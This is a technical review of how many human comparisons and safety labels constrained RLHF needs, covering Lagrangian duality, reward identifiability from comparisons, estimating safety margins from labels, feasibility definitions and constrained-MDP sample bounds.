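# Sample complexity of constrained preference-based alignment

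## The constrained alignment problem and how its sample complexity is counted

Constrained alignment trains a language model to do as well as possible on one quality while keeping a second quality, on average, above a set level. Usually helpfulness is the goal and harmlessness is the requirement, and the two can conflict on a single prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is more harmless. A model that refuses everything would be safe but nearly useless, so the developer looks for the most helpful model whose average harmlessness is above the set level.

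The developer can't measure either quality directly, so they learn about both from people's judgments, which cost money, or from models fitted to such judgments, which cost little to use but can be wrong. Sample complexity is the number of judgments, or of other samples, needed to come close to the best model that meets the requirement. Most of what researchers know about it consists of theorems, which share a common set-up.

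### From comparisons to a constrained problem

Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref. A policy, such as a language model, gives a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. The reference policy is normally a model that developers have fine-tuned on good examples. It produces two responses to a prompt, and a person judges which is better on a stated criterion. Each such judgment is called a comparison.

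To get from comparisons to numbers, nearly all of this literature assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Developers then fit the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This function maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. The likelihood depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine an absolute threshold.

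Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes one fitted reward and looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL strength β sets how heavily this shift is penalised. The penalty is useful because the fitted reward is only a proxy, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that optimising a proxy alone often makes the true performance worse.

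The constrained problem has two unknown rewards, a target reward r1 and a constraint reward r2, and a threshold b:

maximise E_π[r1] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π[r2] ≥ b.

Some papers put an upper limit on a cost, which is the same constraint with the cost equal to −r2. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses η for β, while other papers use η for 1/β, so a large η means a strong penalty in the former and a weak one in the latter.

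The constraint applies to an average, so it allows some harmful responses if enough others offset them. Latham and Moharrami warn that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or individual responses.

### The multiplier

The standard way to handle the constraint is to move it into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r1] + λ(E_π[r2] − b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

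For a fixed λ this is ordinary RLHF with the combined reward r1 + λ r2, and it has an exact solution. Define

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r1(x,y) + λ r2(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r1 + λ r2 = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Substitute that into the Lagrangian and the reference policy cancels:

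L(π, λ) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_λ) + β · E[log Z_λ(x)] − λb.

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy for this λ is π_λ.

A small made-up case shows what λ does. Take one prompt and two responses, an answer and a refusal, which the reference policy gives equally often. The answer has r1 = 1 and r2 = −0.6, the refusal has r1 = 0 and r2 = 0.4, the threshold is 0 and β is 0.5. If the policy answers with probability p, the average constraint reward is 0.4 − p, so p may not exceed 0.4. With λ = 0 the formula gives p = 0.88, far over the limit. With λ = 1 the two responses tie on combined reward and p = 0.5, still too high. With λ = 2, p drops to 0.12, which is safe but gives away helpfulness for nothing. The right value is about 1.20, where p is exactly 0.4. (The policy then gives the bad answer four times in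 ten, which is what a constraint on an average permits.)

A weight picked in advance will generally miss the constrained optimum, as Huang and colleagues point out in broad terms. Dai and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained models at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above over-optimised one quality at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than a weight adjusted during training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

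A right value of λ exists if the problem has slack, meaning that some policy beats the threshold by a margin ρ > 0. This requirement is Slater's condition, and under it strong duality holds. This means that if we maximize the Lagrangian over policies for each λ, the smallest of these maxima equals the value of the constrained problem. The λ that gives the smallest maximum is written λ⋆, and the policy π_λ at λ⋆ is the best policy that meets the constraint. This reduces the search over all policies to a search for one number, so Huang and colleagues find that number first and train the model only once.

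Slack also limits how large the multiplier can be. Write V(π) for the target reward minus the KL penalty, and let π̃ be a policy with slack ρ. At λ⋆ the best Lagrangian value is the constrained optimum, which cannot exceed V_0, the optimum without any constraint. But π̃ is one of the policies in the running, so that same value is at least V(π̃) + λ⋆ρ. Rearranging gives the bound that Latham and Moharrami use:

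λ⋆ ≤ (V_0 − V(π̃)) / ρ.

In the two-response case, the policy that always refuses clears the threshold with a slack of 0.4. This gives a bound of 2.66, while the true value is 1.20. If the slack were only 0.04, the bound would be ten times larger.

Latham and Moharrami show that if the fitted rewards are off by at most ε1 for r1 and ε2 for r2, the best Lagrangian value moves by at most ε1 + λε2. When the slack is small, λ can be large, so errors in the constraint reward count for more in this bound. This is one way a constraint can raise the number of judgments a developer has to buy.

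All of this assumes that a policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. A real model is a neural network with a fixed architecture. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem, expressed in the network's parameters, loses the concavity these results rely on. Latham and Moharrami assume that π_λ can be computed exactly, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

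### What a sample-complexity statement contains

A typical theorem guarantees that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm given N samples of a certain kind returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose error is at most ε. Each part of this statement can leave important details unstated.

Besides comparisons, an algorithm may use three other kinds of sample. Safety labels are yes-or-no judgments of whether a single response is acceptable. Reward-model calls use an already trained model to score a response, without a new human judgment. Policy samples are the responses or longer interactions that the algorithm generates as it runs. Authors often use N for whichever of these they count. In Latham and Moharrami's analysis, N is the number of response pairs, but each pair is judged on both criteria, so the analysis requires 2N comparisons. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to find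 the multiplier with 128 responses drawn from a reference model over 1,000 prompts. Their safety scores come from an existing model, so the illustration requires no new human labels.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) counts interactions separately from human queries, since the two can change independently. One of its algorithms uses one human comparison per round and learns how the environment behaves from additional, unjudged runs. Its query count grows linearly with the complexity of the reward class, rather than cubically as in a more generic construction in the same paper, while the number of interactions stays about the same.

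Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that their algorithm for a constrained problem uses on the order of ε^(−6) + d³ε^(−5) interactions and ε^(−8) + d⁵ε^(−7) human queries, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of policy parameters. The queries, which include both comparisons and safety labels, outnumber the interactions because several people judge each one. Halving ε multiplies the leading term by 64 for interactions and by 256 for queries. The standard for success is unusually demanding, since every policy the algorithm runs during training has to meet the constraint.

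The error ε consists of two errors, a shortfall in the objective and a violation of the constraint, and neither means much without the other. In the two-response case, the best constrained policy has a value of 0.39 and the policy that ignores the constraint has a value of 0.72, so the second policy looks better than optimal if only the shortfall is measured. It also matters which policy has the small error. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the shortfall averaged over all rounds of training, but developers deploy the last policy. Li and colleagues stress that with standard methods of this type, the average can converge while the last policy keeps oscillating.

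The failure probability δ has little effect on the number of samples required, because it usually enters through a log(1/δ) term added to a much larger one. Latham and Moharrami's bound grows with d + log(1/δ), where d is now the number of features in the reward model. With the 768 features in their experiment, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the required number of samples by less than one percent.

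The sample complexity bounds depend heavily on their assumptions. The rewards must be linear in known features, the comparisons must be informative in every feature direction, and some policy must satisfy the constraints with positive slack. If the rewards are not linear in those features, part of the error may remain however many comparisons the developer collects.

Many of these theorems give the error as a function of N, and turning that into a number of samples is a line of algebra. Latham and Moharrami's error in the fitted rewards has the form

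error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/N).

Asking for the right-hand side to be at most ε and squaring gives

N ≥ C² · (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

An error of order N^(−1/2) thus means that reaching error ε requires on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

In this bound, C² contains the factor (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B))², where B is the largest absolute value a reward may have. This factor is about 91 for B = 1 and about 3,200 for B = 2. It grows with B because, under the Bradley-Terry model, people nearly always choose the same response when two are far apart in reward, so another comparison adds almost no information about the size of the gap.

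The number of samples needed does not always scale as 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains a requirement of order 1/ε for the unconstrained problem with a fixed dataset of comparisons. This rate is possible because the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the optimal policy close to the reference policy.

### Upper and lower bounds

The results so far are all upper bounds. Each gives a number of samples with which a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem that fits the assumptions. A better algorithm might need fewer, or a sharper proof might show that the same algorithm does. A lower bound is a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. The sample complexity is known only when the upper and lower bounds agree.

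*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that for a simpler problem. Its learner has a fixed dataset with S prompts and A possible responses, and observes noisy rewards directly, with no comparisons and no constraint. The paper studies the minimax risk, which is the average error of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is worst for it. A coefficient C* (unrelated to the constant C above) measures how much more often the optimal policy gives a response than the reference policy does. With n samples, the error is of order √(SAC*/n) when the KL penalty is weak and SAC*/(βn) when it is strong. Ji and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for both cases that match up to logarithmic factors. For any fixed β, the faster 1/n rate applies once n is large enough.

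The distinction matters when estimating how many more judgments a constraint requires. If the best known upper bound with a constraint is ten times the best known upper bound without one, the constraint may require more judgments, or the proof may be loose. The ε^(−8) of Chen and colleagues is an upper bound, which by itself is not evidence that so many judgments are necessary.

### Where the formulation came from

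The combination of separate human judgments, two fitted models and a Lagrangian goes back to *Safe RLHF*. Dai and colleagues had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The team fitted a reward model and a cost model to these data. They first required every response to satisfy the constraint, found that too hard to enforce, and constrained the average instead. Training alternated between updating the language model and updating λ. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45%.

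That is a strong experimental result, but it came with no theorem on how many judgments the method needs. Theoretical work followed from 2024. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) expressed the best constrained policy in terms of the optimal multiplier, and Latham and Moharrami credit it with statistical bounds on both optimality and constraint violation. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), who present a competing method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that those bounds include the gap between the multiplier used and the optimal one, which can be arbitrarily large. They also object that the guarantee of Huang and colleagues rests on a feasibility assumption that is hard to verify. They concede that their own results cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the assumptions and aims differ.

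The number of samples constrained alignment needs depends on which feedback is counted, what counts as success, and whether the algorithm works from a fixed dataset or collects new judgments as it learns. A definition of success must specify whether the final policy may violate the constraint slightly or not at all, and whether the policies run during training must also meet it. It also matters how many more samples are needed than for the same problem without the constraint. For learners that observe rewards directly, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, found bounds that exceed the best known unconstrained ones by only a logarithmic factor in the number of constraints, but human comparisons give only noisy, indirect evidence about those rewards.

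## What comparisons and safety labels can identify

No number of comparisons can show whether a policy's responses are safe enough, because comparisons determine only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt alone, f(x), to the reward r2(x,y) leaves these differences and all comparison probabilities unchanged, but moves the policy's score from E_π[r2] to E_π[r2] + E[f(x)]. As Latham and Moharrami point out, a threshold is therefore meaningful only on a reward scale whose zero point is already fixed.

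Take again the two-response example, in which the reference policy answers half the time and the threshold is 0. The second row of the table has the original rewards, and the other rows shift them by an offset:

| Offset | r2 of the answer | r2 of the refusal | Refusal judged safer | Answers the constraint allows | Right multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 73% | no policy complies | none |
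| 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 73% | up to 40% | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 73% | up to 70% | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 73% | any share | 0 |

A policy that answers half the time scores −0.1 in the second row, which misses the threshold, and 0.2 in the third, which meets it. Even a million comparisons would fit all four rows equally well.

The candidate policies π_λ do not depend on the offset f(x), because it multiplies both the numerator of π_λ and its normalising sum by exp(λf(x)/β), which cancels. Comparisons on both criteria therefore determine the whole range of trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, but not where the threshold lies on that range. Locating the threshold requires only one more number, the mean of f(x), because the constraint averages over prompts.

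Some theorems use an absolute threshold but take only comparisons as input, so they rely on an assumption to fix the reward's zero point. Latham and Moharrami's linear model, r2 = θ·φ(x,y), assumes that comparisons are informative in every direction of the features φ. A combination of features that depended only on the prompt would cancel out of every difference and violate this assumption, so the model cannot have a separate offset. The feature map therefore determines the zero point. Adding a prompt-dependent vector to φ shifts every absolute reward but leaves the differences, and so the fitted θ, unchanged. For this reason, Latham and Moharrami ask that the threshold be set on the same calibrated scale as the reward.

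### A margin over the reference policy

One way out is to drop the absolute threshold and ask for an improvement over the reference policy:

E_π[r2] − E_π_ref[r2] ≥ m.

The offset adds E[f(x)] to both terms, so it cancels. Huang and colleagues use this form partly for its invariance and partly because m directly sets how much safer the new model has to be. This form also lets their PeCAN method work from preference data without a pre-trained reward or safety model.

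The two forms are mathematically equivalent, since m = b − E_π_ref[r2] converts one into the other, but the conversion needs the reference policy's absolute score, which comparisons cannot supply. A developer who picks m directly imposes a different requirement. In the example, a margin of 0.1 limits answers to 40% at every offset, which matches the threshold in the second row of the table. In the third row, the reference policy was already acceptable, so the margin reduces helpfulness unnecessarily. In the first row, the trained policy satisfies the margin even though no policy is acceptable.

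A threshold given as an absolute number can also work as a margin. In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami constrain helpfulness and maximise safety, the reverse of the usual roles. They set the helpfulness threshold at −0.6473, which is the reference policy's fitted score plus 70% of the gap between that score and the score from always choosing the more helpful response. An offset in the fitted reward would move the threshold along with the scores, so the threshold works as a margin. They caution that it is not an externally calibrated floor.

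### Safety labels as comparisons with the threshold

The other way out is to buy a different kind of judgment. Dai and colleagues imagine a virtual response y0 that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. An annotator who calls a response safe is then, in effect, preferring it to y0 on safety, and the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(y labelled safe) = σ(r2(x,y) − b).

Nobody has to write y0, because its reward is b by definition. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same device for whole interactions, as do Chen and colleagues. Du and colleagues use the formula for single responses.

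Safety labels can reveal an offset. In the second row of the table, 35% of people call the answer safe, compared with 43% in the third row. Telling the two rows apart reliably takes several hundred labels, and it can't be done with comparisons alone.

Under this model, a response lies on the threshold when half the annotators would call it safe. That standard is lax for a dangerous subject. A developer can tighten it by requiring the average to clear b by a margin, and Dai and colleagues include a constant in their constraint for this purpose.

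### From labels to a policy's average

The constraint concerns E_π[r2] − b, the average margin over the policy's own responses. A developer cannot estimate this average correctly by drawing many responses, getting one label for each, and applying the inverse of the logistic function, σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), to the overall share of "safe" labels. Collecting more labels does not remove the error.

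Suppose three quarters of a policy's responses have a safety margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of −4. The true average is −0.25, so the policy violates the constraint. People label the first group safe 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so 55% of all labels are safe. Applying the inverse logistic function to 55% gives an estimated average margin of +0.21, and the policy appears to comply. The estimate is wrong because the logistic function flattens out at both ends. A very harmful response lowers the share of safe labels only slightly more than a moderately harmful one does, but it lowers the average margin much more.

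Du et al. and Chen et al. therefore do the inversion before averaging. The algorithm draws N responses from the current policy and asks M people whether each one is safe. For each response, it computes the share p̂ who said "safe" and turns that share into an estimated margin. It then averages the N margins.

When the share p̂ comes from only M answers, σ⁻¹(p̂) is infinite if all M people agree, because p̂ is then 0 or 1. With ten people and a true margin of 3, that happens about 61% of the time. Even where the inverse is finite, it is biased, again because σ⁻¹ is curved. No formula can remove this bias completely, because the expected value of any function of M yes-or-no answers is a polynomial in p, and log(p/(1 − p)) is not.

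To deal with the infinities, these analyses assume that every true margin lies in a known range from −G to G, so the true p lies between σ(−G) and σ(G). *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method* clips any p̂ outside this interval to the nearer end. Chen and colleagues instead extend σ⁻¹ beyond each end of the interval along the tangent line at that end.

The tangent keeps the function smooth, which leads to a better bound. Write z for a response's true margin, p = σ(z), and g for the extended inverse, so that g(p) = z. Let L2 be the largest absolute value that the second derivative of σ⁻¹ takes inside the interval. Outside it the slope of g is constant, so the slope never changes faster than L2 anywhere, and a second-order expansion gives

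|g(p̂) − z − g′(p)(p̂ − p)| ≤ (L2/2)(p̂ − p)².

Now average over the possible answers of the M people. The share p̂ equals p on average, so the term with g′(p) disappears. The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/M, which is at most 1/(4M). Therefore

|E[g(p̂)] − z| ≤ L2/(8M).

Clipping puts a kink at each end of the interval, where the expansion fails. A cruder bound still holds. If L is the steepest slope of σ⁻¹ inside the interval, the error is at most L·|p̂ − p|, which is at most L/(2√M) on average.

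For G = 2, L is about 9.5 and L2 is about 69. To guarantee a bias below 0.01, the tangent bound requires about 860 people per response and the clipping bound about 227,000. The clipping figure is an upper bound, and it is far higher than needed for responses well inside the interval, where clipping rarely happens. At the edge, though, the bias does shrink only as 1/√M. For a response with a margin of exactly 2, clipping removes the overestimates and keeps the underestimates, so with 100 people the estimate is about 0.1 too low on average. With the tangent, it is about 0.02 too high.

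Both bounds get worse quickly as the range widens. Increasing G from 2 to 4 multiplies both L2 and the number of people the tangent bound requires by about 45.

Averaging over N responses reduces their random errors at the rate 1/√N, so an overall accuracy of α requires N of order 1/α². The bias does not cancel, so M must be large enough to control it, which requires M of order 1/α with the tangent. One estimate at one point in training therefore takes on the order of 1/α³ labels. The clipping guarantee requires M of order 1/α², for a total of order 1/α⁴ labels. The bound of Du and colleagues also implies 1/α⁴, because it contains separate terms of order 1/√N and 1/√M. Their algorithm uses the plain inverse, without clipping or tangents.

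Neither study asked people for that many labels. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 evaluators per response with existing reward and cost models. Du and colleagues, who say collecting human feedback online is expensive, either fixed the multiplier or took costs from an open-source cost model.

### Fitting one model to single labels

Dai and colleagues avoid repeated labels by pooling across responses. They train a single cost model on both kinds of judgment. Written with r̂ for the fitted constraint reward, the training maximises the sum of

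log σ(r̂(safer response) − r̂(other response))

over all comparisons, plus

log σ(r̂(y) − b) for each response labelled safe, and log σ(b − r̂(y)) for each labelled unsafe.

The comparisons inform the differences between responses' scores, and the labels fix the zero point. One label per response is enough because the model never has to convert the share of a response's labels that say "safe" into a score. Each label also informs the estimates for other responses that the model treats as similar. For a linear model with d features, this is logistic regression with an intercept. If the features are informative, the error shrinks like √(d/n) with n labels, so reaching error α takes on the order of d/α² labels, which is fewer than 1/α³ when α is below 1/d.

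The saving requires assumptions that the method with M people does not. The family of models has to contain the true reward, as in the theorems on comparisons. The fitted model must also be accurate on the trained policy's responses, which may be unlike the labelled ones, whereas the M people judge new responses from the current policy. Finally, the same r2, on the same scale, has to underlie both kinds of judgment. If people are more erratic when they judge a single response than when they compare two, the joint fit is wrong for at least one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues and *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method* allow each task its own link function, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability, but they assume that the learner knows all of these functions.

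The experiments of Dai and colleagues show that combining comparisons with safety labels is useful, but not that the resulting average costs are accurate. Their cost models classified test responses as safe or unsafe with 95.62% accuracy in the first training round and about 85% in the two later ones, and ranked pairs correctly about 75% of the time. Classification accuracy only measures whether r̂ − b has the right sign, while the constraint also depends on its size. When they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, they had no basis for adjusting the multiplier, and the method became optimisation with a fixed weight.

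### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

Most experiments on constrained alignment use PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset (*PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2024). The version that Latham and Moharrami use has about 74,000 training pairs and 7,000 test pairs. Each entry has a prompt, two responses from one of three Alpaca models, a "safer" label for the less harmful response, and a "better" label for the more helpful one. Both labels are comparisons, so they do not identify the zero point. The harmlessness data also include information about each response on its own, which is needed for an absolute threshold. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that models trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences were significantly safer than models trained on a single preference.

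Dai and colleagues describe how their 2023 data were annotated, though the procedure for the larger version may differ in some details. The model produced three to six different responses to each prompt. Crowdworkers first labeled each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs on the two criteria. A risk in any harm category made a response unsafe. Crowdworkers could also mark a pair as invalid. The researchers inspected 10% of the work and agreed with at least 90% of what they inspected. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference instead of ranking on two criteria, the researchers agreed with less than 80%.

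The sample counts in the theorems correspond only loosely to the amount of labeling work. Six responses to a prompt form 15 pairs, which require 30 comparisons (two per pair) and six safety labels. In Latham and Moharrami's theorem, N would be 15. The theorem allows the two judgments on a pair to depend on each other in any way, but it requires different pairs to be independent draws, and these 15 share a prompt and six responses. They carry less information than 15 pairs from 15 prompts, but they also take less work to label, because a worker who has read the six responses can compare them without reading new ones for each pair.

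Repeated labels have the opposite economics, since each of the M people has to read the response. Dai and colleagues report average wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. If a safety judgment took one minute, which is only a guess, labels from the 860 people in the calculation above would cost between $100 and $130 for a single response. At the same pace, one comparison on each of the 74,000 training pairs would cost about $8,700 to $11,200. So a theorem that counts both labels and comparisons as "queries" may be of little use for estimating cost.

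### Where the label model can fail

The discussion above assumes that the logistic function is the true link. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method* explains that each judgment reflects a reward plus a random error, and that the distribution of the error determines the link. Gumbel errors give the logistic function, while normal errors give the probit model, which uses the normal distribution function. Both links equal one half at the threshold, so a developer who uses the wrong one still gets the sign right for each response, given enough labels.

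The estimated average margin can have the wrong sign. Suppose people follow the probit model, and a policy produces responses with a margin of 2 in 32% of cases and −1 in the rest. The true average is −0.04, but logistic inversion gives margins of 3.76 and −1.67, which average +0.07. A larger N or M would not reveal the mistake.

The bias bound also requires the M answers to be independent, but annotators who share instructions and training tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of answers on a response has a correlation of 0.05, 256 people supply about as much information as 19 independent people, and no number of people can supply more than 20 independent people would. The experiment by Chen and colleagues could not show this effect because it used simulated evaluators, which are independent by construction.

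Finally, when half the annotators call a response safe, the model places it at the safety threshold, as if each annotator were undecided. The annotators may instead form two groups, each sure of its answer. The agreement rate on safety that Dai and colleagues report cannot distinguish between these cases. Latham and Moharrami's original motivation was a constraint on the welfare of a protected group, and they note that reading the constraint this way requires preferences from an identified group and a justified threshold for that group. Pooled labels do not provide the group's preferences or a justified threshold.

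Comparisons are less affected than safety labels by differences in annotators' strictness. If a strict annotator and a lenient one differ only in their safety thresholds, each person's threshold cancels when that person compares two responses, so both give the same comparison probabilities. This cancellation is also why comparisons cannot identify the threshold. The threshold does not cancel in safety labels, so the zero point depends on who did the labelling.

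## What counts as feasible, and what constraints cost when rewards are observed

Even when the reward scale has a fixed zero point, "the policy meets the constraint" can mean several things, and the number of samples needed depends on which meaning a theorem guarantees. The two-response example shows how they differ. An answer has a target reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −0.6, a refusal has 0 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0. A policy's value is its average target reward minus the KL penalty.

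| Policy | Share of answers | Value | Average constraint reward | Violation at most 0.05 | No violation | Every response acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the constraint | 88% | 0.72 | −0.48 | no | no | no |
| Slightly over the limit | 45% | 0.45 | −0.05 | yes | no | no |
| Constrained optimum | 40% | 0.39 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplier of 2 | 12% | −0.04 | 0.28 | yes | yes | no |
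| Always refuses | 0% | −0.35 | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |

Relaxed feasibility requires the returned policy to have a value within ε of the constrained optimum and an average constraint reward of at least b − ε. Strict feasibility has the same value requirement but requires an average constraint reward of at least b. With ε = 0.05, the policy that answers 45% of the time passes the relaxed test but fails the strict one.

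That policy also has a higher value than the constrained optimum, so its optimality gap is negative. How far can a violation raise the value? At the optimal multiplier λ⋆, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the constrained optimum V⋆, so every policy satisfies

V(π) + λ⋆(E_π[r2] − b) ≤ V⋆.

A policy that violates the constraint by ε can therefore beat the constrained optimum by at most λ⋆ε. In the example λ⋆ is 1.20, and a violation of 0.05 gains about 0.06. If λ⋆ were 50, a violation of 0.01 could gain as much as 0.5. In that case a small reported gap means little unless the violation is reported too, even if it is tiny.

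### Averages over prompts

The example has only one prompt, which is dangerous. Suppose that half of all prompts are now harmless, and that every response to them has a constraint reward of 0.4. The average constraint reward over all prompts then stays at or above 0 as long as the policy answers the dangerous prompt at most 80% of the time. The limit was 40% before, although the dangerous prompt and its rewards are the same. A developer can therefore loosen the constraint by accident when adding harmless prompts to the training set.

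The reverse can happen after deployment. If the policy answers the dangerous prompt 80% of the time and the share of dangerous prompts rises from one half to three quarters, the average constraint reward falls from 0 to −0.2. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover such a shift.

A requirement on every response is much stricter. Only the policy that always refuses meets it here, and that policy's value is 0.74 lower than the constrained optimum's. No finite multiplier produces that policy, because π_λ gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can give. A developer who needs this guarantee has to get it some other way, for example by filtering responses.

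It also matters whether the policies an algorithm runs while learning must satisfy the constraints, as Chen and colleagues require. This question does not arise for a learner with a fixed dataset, because its intermediate policies never produce responses that anyone reads.

### Mixtures and last policies

Many theorems on constrained learning give guarantees for a random mixture of all the policies from training. To use the mixture, the developer would keep every policy and draw one at random for each conversation.

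Suppose the multiplier alternates between 0.63 and 2 during training. The resulting policies answer 68% and 12% of the time. Their mixture answers just under 40% of the time, so it meets the constraint and is close to optimal. But half of the policies in the mixture are far over the limit, and whether the last one complies depends on when training stops.

Without a KL penalty, mixtures are hard to avoid. In the example, the best policy for a fixed multiplier λ would then always answer if λ is below 1 and always refuse if λ is above 1, whereas the constrained optimum answers 40% of the time. With the KL penalty, π_λ changes smoothly with λ, so a single policy can meet the threshold exactly. The remaining difficulty is getting training to converge to that policy.

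Plain alternating updates may not settle. Li and colleagues explain why with a problem in which one player chooses x to maximise the product xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the updates are

x ← x + αy, y ← y − αx.

The squares of the two new values sum to (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The policy and the multiplier can cycle in a similar way, since a safer policy lowers the multiplier and a lower multiplier makes the policy less safe.

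Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method, in which each update uses a prediction of the next gradient. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier moves along 2g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the current gradient, so the method assumes that the latest change in the gradient will repeat. They prove that the last policy π_t and the last multiplier λ_t satisfy

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + (λ⋆ − λ_t)² ≤ C · κ^(t−1)

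for constants C and κ < 1. The theorem requires positive slack, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that each policy update is exact.

This bound implies relaxed feasibility. If constraint rewards lie between −R and R, a policy at KL distance D from the optimum violates the constraint by at most R√(2D), by Pinsker's inequality. The violation is therefore at most ε whenever D is at most ε²/(2R²). The bound on D shrinks geometrically, so halving ε adds only a fixed number of steps. For a neural network with inexact updates, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the error in each update.

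On a toy problem much like the two-response example, the optimistic method converges while the plain method keeps oscillating. Both methods are then used to train a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts, with step sizes deliberately large enough to destabilise the plain method. The optimistic method ends with better scores on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that it tolerates large steps, though the plain method might do as well with smaller ones.

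The theorem is about optimisation, and t counts training steps. Li and colleagues take the reward models as given, so these steps use no new human judgments, and the result does not establish how many a developer needs to collect. If the fitted constraint reward were 0.1 too high for every response in the two-response example, the method's last policy would converge to one that answers half the time and violates the true constraint by 0.1.

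### Replacing human judges with observed rewards

Removing human judgment from the problem helps show how many of the required samples are due to the constraint itself. The standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a learner moves through S possible states and picks one of A actions in each. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step yields a target reward and a constraint reward, both between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximize the total target reward while keeping the total constraint reward at least b on average.

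Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study this problem with discounting, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted total when every step yields a reward of 1. Their learner knows both reward functions but not the transition probabilities. It has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state, and each draw counts as one sample. The slack ρ is the margin by which the safest policy beats the threshold. Their setting has no KL penalty.

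Up to logarithmic factors, they prove that these numbers of samples suffice:

| Requirement | Samples that suffice | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | SAH³/ε² | matches |
| Relaxed feasibility | SAH³/ε² | matches, from the unconstrained problem |
| Strict feasibility | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | matches, for small ε and γ close to 1 |

The first row comes from earlier work. In this setting, a constraint that the policy may violate by ε requires almost no extra samples, while one that it may not violate at all can require many more. The strict bound has a matching lower bound, so a tighter proof could not remove this increase.

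The strict rate is (H/ρ)² times the relaxed rate. Reducing the slack ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the strict rate by 25. With H = 10, the strict rate is 400 times the relaxed one at a slack of 0.5 and 10,000 times at a slack of 0.1, if constants and logarithms are ignored.

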